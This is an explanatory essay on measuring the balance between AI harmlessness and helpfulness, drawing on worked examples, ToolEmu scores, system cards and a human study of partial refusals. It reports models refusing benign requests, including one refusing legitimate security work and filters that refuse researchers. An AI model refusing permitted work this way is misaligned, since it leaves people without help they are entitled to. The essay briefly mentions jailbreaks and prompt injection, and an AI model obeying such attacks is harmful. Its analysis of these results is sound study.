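An invented example shows how the protocol could change a result. P is a new LoRA method that trains 40 million parameters, and Q is full fine-tuning of the same eight-billion-parameter model. P's developers tune P carefully but run Q only once, at P's learning rate. P gives harmful answers to 6% of harmful prompts and useful answers to 84% of benign ones, compared with 10% and 80% for Q, so P does better on both measures.

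A second team gives each method 24 runs, covering six learning rates and four strengths. Q's best learning rate turns out to be a tenth of P's. The team sets a harm limit of 6% and treats an increase of up to one point as negligible. On 2,000 new harmful prompts and 2,000 new benign ones, the chosen settings score as follows:

| Method | Harm (%) | Useful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| P | 5.9 | 84.5 |
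| Q | 5.6 | 88.0 |

Only Q gives a useful answer to 170 of the benign prompts, and only P does to 100. Q therefore leads by 3.5 points, with a margin of about ±1.6. Among the harmful prompts, only P gives a harmful answer to 40 and only Q does to 34, so Q's harm rate is 0.3 points lower, with a margin of about ±0.8. Q could be up to half a point more harmful than P, which is within the negligible range. Q also leads in usefulness by 2.4 to 4.3 points in four more pairs of training runs with different seeds, so the ranking has reversed and the tuning is the only cause.

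In the same runs, a different method may be better at another harm limit. If P keeps 79% useful answers at 2% harm and Q keeps only 74%, a developer with that stricter limit should choose P.

The choice between P and Q could also depend on computing resources. If each run takes 30 processor-hours for P and 45 for Q, a 24-run search takes 720 hours for P and 1,080 for Q. With only 720 hours available, Q would get 16 runs. Full fine-tuning also needs much more memory, so a developer with modest hardware might have to use P even at the 6% limit.

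None of this would explain why Q does better at 6%. Finding out would take further experiments, such as raising P's rank in steps while keeping the data and objective fixed and retuning the learning rate each time.

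## What released models and their users show

A released model can show that high harmlessness and high helpfulness are possible together. It usually can't show which safety method produced this combination, because models also differ in size, training data and the filters around them, and outsiders can't retrain a model with only one factor changed.

### Twenty-eight models on the same tasks

Plaut first ran ready-made models on ToolEmu's 144 simulated tool-use tasks to collect data for the training experiments in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*. The published scores cover 28 entries, 19 for open-weight models and nine for OpenAI models, and some entries are the same model in different settings. Qwen 3 32B and GPT-5 mini each rated the attempts from 0 to 3 for helpfulness and for safety.

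The table shows seven of the 28 entries. Bold entries are on the Pareto front of all 28 under that judge. "Thinking" models reason in writing before they act, and "4-bit" models have heavily compressed weights.

| Model | Helpfulness (Qwen judge) | Safety (Qwen judge) | Helpfulness (GPT judge) | Safety (GPT judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | **2.49** | **2.62** | **2.66** | **2.28** |
| GPT-5.1 | **2.60** | **2.51** | 2.48 | 2.19 |
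| GPT-5.2 | 2.49 | 2.40 | **2.68** | **2.12** |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.60 | 1.77 | 2.56 | 1.34 |
| Qwen 3 14B, thinking | **2.73** | **1.80** | 2.61 | 1.42 |
| Qwen 3 32B, thinking, 4-bit | **2.81** | **1.73** | 2.58 | 1.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.25 | 1.39 | 2.06 | 0.90 |

With Qwen as the judge, GPT-5.1 is as helpful as GPT-4.1 and much safer, so it dominates GPT-4.1. GPT-5 is safer still but 0.11 points less helpful than GPT-4.1. With GPT-5 mini as the judge, GPT-5 dominates GPT-4.1, and GPT-5.1 is slightly less helpful than GPT-4.1. The front also shrinks from four entries to two, and only GPT-5 is on it under both judges.

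Most of these changes are small enough to be noise. If the scores on individual tasks have a standard deviation of about 1, the difference between two models has a margin of error of about 0.23 points, or somewhat less because both models were given the same tasks. Qwen 3 14B is on the first front partly because it beats Qwen 3 30B by 0.02 on each measure. Two entries for Qwen 3 32B in thinking mode differ only in how much the weights are compressed, and their scores are 0.04 to 0.06 apart. Without thinking, the same two versions are 0.20 apart on helpfulness under the GPT judge.

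The safety gap between GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 is far larger, at 0.85 points with one judge and 0.94 with the other. All five GPT-5 models in the data, including the small GPT-5 nano, are safer than all 23 other entries under both judges. Their helpfulness is close to that of the best open models, so on these tasks a model can score highly on both measures.

The judges may favour some models. The Qwen judge gave all 19 open-weight entries higher helpfulness scores than the GPT judge did, by 0.12 to 0.53 points. The GPT judge gave higher scores to four of the five GPT-5 models, by 0.11 to 0.19 points. This judge, GPT-5 mini, may score its own family's style more highly, or it may be better at recognising when a tool call did what the user wanted. The Qwen judge shows no similar preference for its own family, since the gap between the judges was smaller for Qwen 3 models than for most other open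 ones. Human ratings of a sample of the attempts would help to settle whether either judge is biased.

### Better models can improve on both scores

Among the 19 open-weight entries, the more helpful models also tend to be safer. The correlation between the two scores is +0.88 with the Qwen judge and +0.66 with the GPT judge. But when Plaut trained individual models, safety and helpfulness moved in opposite directions. Both results can hold because training a model for safety may make it more cautious, while a more capable model can be better both at noticing a missing dose and at looking it up.

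The Qwen 3 models allow a cleaner comparison, since Plaut ran them with and without thinking. According to the Qwen judge, thinking improved both helpfulness and safety scores at every size and compression level. The GPT judge agreed in four of the five pairs, and in the fifth, it rated Qwen 3 30B more helpful but slightly less safe with thinking. Thinking isn't a safety method, so someone who saw only the scores could easily credit safety training with an improvement that came from better reasoning.

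Reasoning may also explain part of the jump from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, but something else probably contributed. GPT-5 reasons before it answers and GPT-4.1 doesn't, yet thinking never raised a Qwen model's safety by more than 0.29 points, about a third of the smaller GPT gap. OpenAI changed its safety training for GPT-5, but it also changed the model and its data, and we can't separate the effects using these scores.

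The open models were much less safe for the helpfulness they reached. Qwen 3 14B, for example, scored 2.73 for helpfulness and 1.80 for safety with the Qwen judge. By the coin-flip calculation, sending about 62% of tasks to Qwen 3 32B and the rest to GPT-5.1 would give the same helpfulness with an average safety of 2.03. No single entry dominates Qwen 3 14B, so it is still on the front, but it lies below the straight line between those two models.

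### Anthropic's system cards

Developers report their tests of a new model in a system card. Anthropic's cards have long reported together the harmless response rate, which is the share of harmful requests that get a harmless response, and the share of benign requests that the model refuses.

In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 gave harmless responses to 98.76% of harmful requests, up from 97.27% for Claude Opus 4. Later that year, it reported 99.78% for Claude Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of benign requests, compared with 0.13% for Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5. The extra refusals mainly concerned subjects such as chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking.

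Taken at face value, the test rates imply that Opus 4.5 gives about ten fewer harmful responses per thousand harmful requests than Opus 4.1, and one more refusal per thousand benign requests. Whether this is a good trade depends on the share of requests that are harmful. If one request in a thousand were harmful and the test rates applied, a million requests would produce about ten fewer harmful responses and a thousand more refusals. The actual number of added refusals would be lower, because the benign test requests are on sensitive subjects that most users don't ask about. The harmless response rates also come from separate cards, so changes in the test could explain some of the difference.

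Scores were so close to the limits that the tests could hardly distinguish one good model from another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 added harder, experimental tests. A lower score on a harder test doesn't mean that a model has become less safe, so scores on the new tests can't extend the earlier series unless Anthropic runs old and new models on both kinds of test.

The most recent results come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September 2026. Opus 5.5 rarely refused benign requests, and Anthropic had described the over-refusal rate of its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, as among the lowest of any recent model. In single exchanges, Opus 5.5's harmless response rate on harmful requests was slightly lower than Opus 5's, mainly because of requests about illegal substances, so by these results it doesn't dominate Opus 5. In longer conversations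 it improved on biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and on influence operations, which are covert attempts to sway public opinion.

The trade-off is clearer when the models act as agents. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 on security tasks, some of them in Claude Code, its programming tool, without the safeguards it adds for customers. Of all the models tested, Opus 5.5 helped most often with benign and dual-use tasks and refused malicious ones least often. Claude Sonnet 5, an earlier model, had moved in the opposite direction. Anthropic found that on cyber-related tasks in Claude Code, it refused malicious requests much more reliably than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

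However, filters and system prompts also affect the responses customers get. Anthropic temporarily gave the cyber safeguards around Opus 5.5 a wider margin against jailbreaks while it works on reducing false alarms. A permissive model with a strict filter may therefore refuse a security researcher more often than the model's own scores suggest. Opus 5 handled harmful requests more safely on Claude.ai, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the API without a system prompt. A single score for Opus 5 would hide that difference.

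Comparing Claude Fable 5.1 with Claude Mythos 5.1 could be a much better experiment than comparing Opus 5.5 with Opus 5. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable and Mythos, the two are configurations of the same model. Fable has additional safeguards that prevent it from doing certain tasks in high-risk, dual-use fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Because the underlying model is the same, running both on the same harmful and benign requests would measure how much the safeguards reduce harmful responses and how much they reduce helpfulness, which the Opus comparison can't do.

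### OpenAI's claim of a Pareto improvement

OpenAI makes a stronger claim for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a Pareto improvement in "safely completing unsafe requests and avoiding unnecessary refusals to harmless requests". The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) supports this with a chart comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5.

The overview describes the second axis as avoiding unnecessary refusals, while the system card describes it as helpfulness on legitimate requests. A model can stop refusing without becoming very helpful, for instance by giving vague answers. However, OpenAI says Astra adds fewer excessive or judgmental caveats, which suggests that the measure covers more than outright refusals.

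The card's main score for harmful requests is the safe completion rate, the share of responses and actions that OpenAI's policies don't prohibit. Despite its name, this score doesn't require an answer to be useful, so it is informative only together with the results on legitimate requests.

OpenAI tested the model without outside safeguards, on conversations representative of difficult real use. Its existing models were doing too well on an older test, so it built this one around cases they had handled badly. This leaves room for scores to improve, but it can also favour a newer model. Suppose an old and a new model each fail on 2% of all requests, and half of each model's failures are on the same requests. On a test made only of the old model's failures, the old model would score 0% and the new one 50%, even though they are equally safe overall.

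The effect of this on Astra's results depends on which models supplied the difficult cases. OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a separate test of jailbreaks, where automated attackers wrote prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. Half of those prompts came from an attacker that had not contributed to Astra's training. That reduces the risk that Astra had just learned patterns in the attacker's prompts, but it doesn't remove the older models' disadvantage.

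OpenAI also reports how Astra performs against attackers who adapt over several messages and try repeatedly. The model passes only if it stays safe in every attempt, which is a much stricter standard than an average. A model that is safe in 99% of independent attempts would stay safe through 100 of them only 37% of the time. Astra did better than earlier models, but a Pareto improvement measured on single attempts may not hold across repeated ones.

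Astra's operating point also varies by user. OpenAI trained it to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. If the flags are accurate, this can improve the trade-off as identity checks do, by using information that isn't in the request. A wrongly flagged user would get a less helpful model, and that could be missed in an average over all users.

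### Changing tests and outside checks

OpenAI says that readers should generally not compare scores from earlier cards with the newest ones, because its policies, data and automated graders change. The older models can also differ from one card to the next. For the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI took its comparison scores from recent versions of earlier models, which may not match the versions it tested at their release. The safest comparisons are between models in the same table.

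The results reported in even a single card can change. By the end of September, OpenAI had corrected Astra's results on HealthBench, a health test, because it had set up the evaluation wrongly. It had also updated some of its alignment tests and added Astra's results on the new versions. Publishing the corrections is good practice, and the need for them shows why others should be able to repeat the measurements.

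Outside evaluators have checked some claims about these models, but mostly not those about harmlessness and over-refusal. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names two organisations that tested the model before release, Frontier Design and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR (2026) had access for ten business days and studied whether Opus 5.5 could greatly speed up AI research. It did not try to assess particular alignment properties, so its findings neither confirm nor contradict the harmlessness and over-refusal results. The agreement was unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

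The security company Gray Swan collaborated on testing Astra against prompt injection, in which malicious instructions hidden in a document or web page are meant to take over an agent. That is a different problem from judging users' requests. Gupta and Tanwisuth included Astra in their independent study of refusals, but they gave it too few requests to check a claim of Pareto improvement.

In *GPT 5.5*, a commentary on an earlier OpenAI card, the blogger thezvi compares OpenAI's figures with a score for GPT-5.4-Thinking from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7. If each developer regularly ran its rivals' latest models on its own tests, Claude and GPT models would face the same prompts and the same judge. A reader can't currently tell from the cards whether Astra or Opus 5.5 has the better combination of scores, because "harmless" in one card and "safe" in the other are based on different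 policies and prompts.

### Safe completions

OpenAI's current score is named after safe-completion training, a method that Yuan and colleagues described in 2025 and that the company used in GPT-5. Earlier OpenAI models learned to decide whether a request was acceptable, then either comply fully or refuse. Safe-completion training focuses instead on the answer, which the model learns to make as helpful as the safety policy allows.

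The reward multiplies helpfulness by safety. For a dual-use question, with both scored from 0 to 1, it might work like this:

| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Bare refusal | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| General explanation without the dangerous details | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

These invented numbers illustrate why the method favours the partial answer. Averaging the two measures instead of multiplying them would give full instructions 0.6 and the bare refusal 0.55, fairly close to the partial answer's 0.8. Multiplying makes a serious failure on either measure much harder to offset.

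Yuan and colleagues compared two released models, GPT-5, which was trained to give safe completions, and its predecessor o3, which was trained to comply or refuse. This comparison shows what users gained from the change of model, but the two models differed in much more than safety training. The controlled experiment described earlier comes much closer to isolating the effect of the method. Both comparisons favoured safe completions, especially on dual-use requests. The unsafe answers that remained also tended to be less severe, which a simple count of unsafe answers would miss.

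The helpfulness results cover only safe answers, including refusals, which can make the gap between two models look larger than it is across all answers. Suppose a refusal scores 1, a full answer scores 4, and the refusal-trained model gets 100 dual-use requests. It refuses 40, gives 20 safe full answers and gives 40 unsafe full answers. Its average score is 2.0 for safe answers and 2.8 for all answers. A second model gives 90 safe partial answers that score 3 and 10 unsafe full answers that score 4, so its averages are 3.0 and 3.1. The second model leads by 1.0 on safe answers but by only 0.3 on all answers.

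Leaving out unsafe answers means that the two helpfulness averages cover different sets of requests, and the refusal-trained model loses many of its most helpful answers. The omission is defensible, since a developer doesn't want to give a model credit for helping with a crime. But reporting the helpfulness of all answers to plainly benign requests would avoid the problem, because a full answer to such a request is almost always safe.

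A more basic limit is that OpenAI wrote the safety policy, trained the models to follow it and scored them against it. The experiment can show that safe-completion training satisfies that policy better. Someone who thinks the policy permits too much detail about computer attacks, for example, would count some "safe" answers as harmful, and the safety gain could shrink or disappear. An independent test would need its own definition of harm and a judge that played no part in the training.

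### How people react to partial answers

Automated judges may value partial answers differently from the people who receive them. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Let Them Down Easy!*, in which 480 participants each rated eight request-response pairs, 3,840 in total. The responses used different strategies, including flat refusal and partial compliance, which gives general information without actionable details. The researchers also varied the user's motive for asking.

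Partial compliance did best, reducing negative perceptions by more than 50% compared with flat refusals. This is a relative reduction, so if 60% of reactions to a refusal were negative, for example, fewer than 30% would be negative after a partial answer. Reactions depended heavily on the type of response and hardly at all on the user's motive.

These results support the idea behind safe completions, since they show that how a model declines affects the people it refuses. But the participants were rating responses, and a response can be pleasant to read without giving users what they need. A pharmacist who asks about a dangerous drug combination might appreciate a polite overview and still have to look up the dose elsewhere. A study that gave people real tasks and measured how many they completed would measure helpfulness more directly.

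The ratings don't measure harmlessness either. If honest and malicious users react in much the same way, a user's satisfaction is not evidence that an answer was safe. An attacker can also build on a partial answer, for example by asking for each missing detail in turn, so the safety of partial answers has to be tested over whole conversations.

Zheng and colleagues then examined nine language models and found that they rarely gave partial answers without being told to. Six reward models also undervalued such answers relative to human ratings, so training a model on those rewards could steer it away from the response that people preferred. On dual-use requests, the newer models that Uppaal and colleagues tested were more likely to help too much than to refuse.
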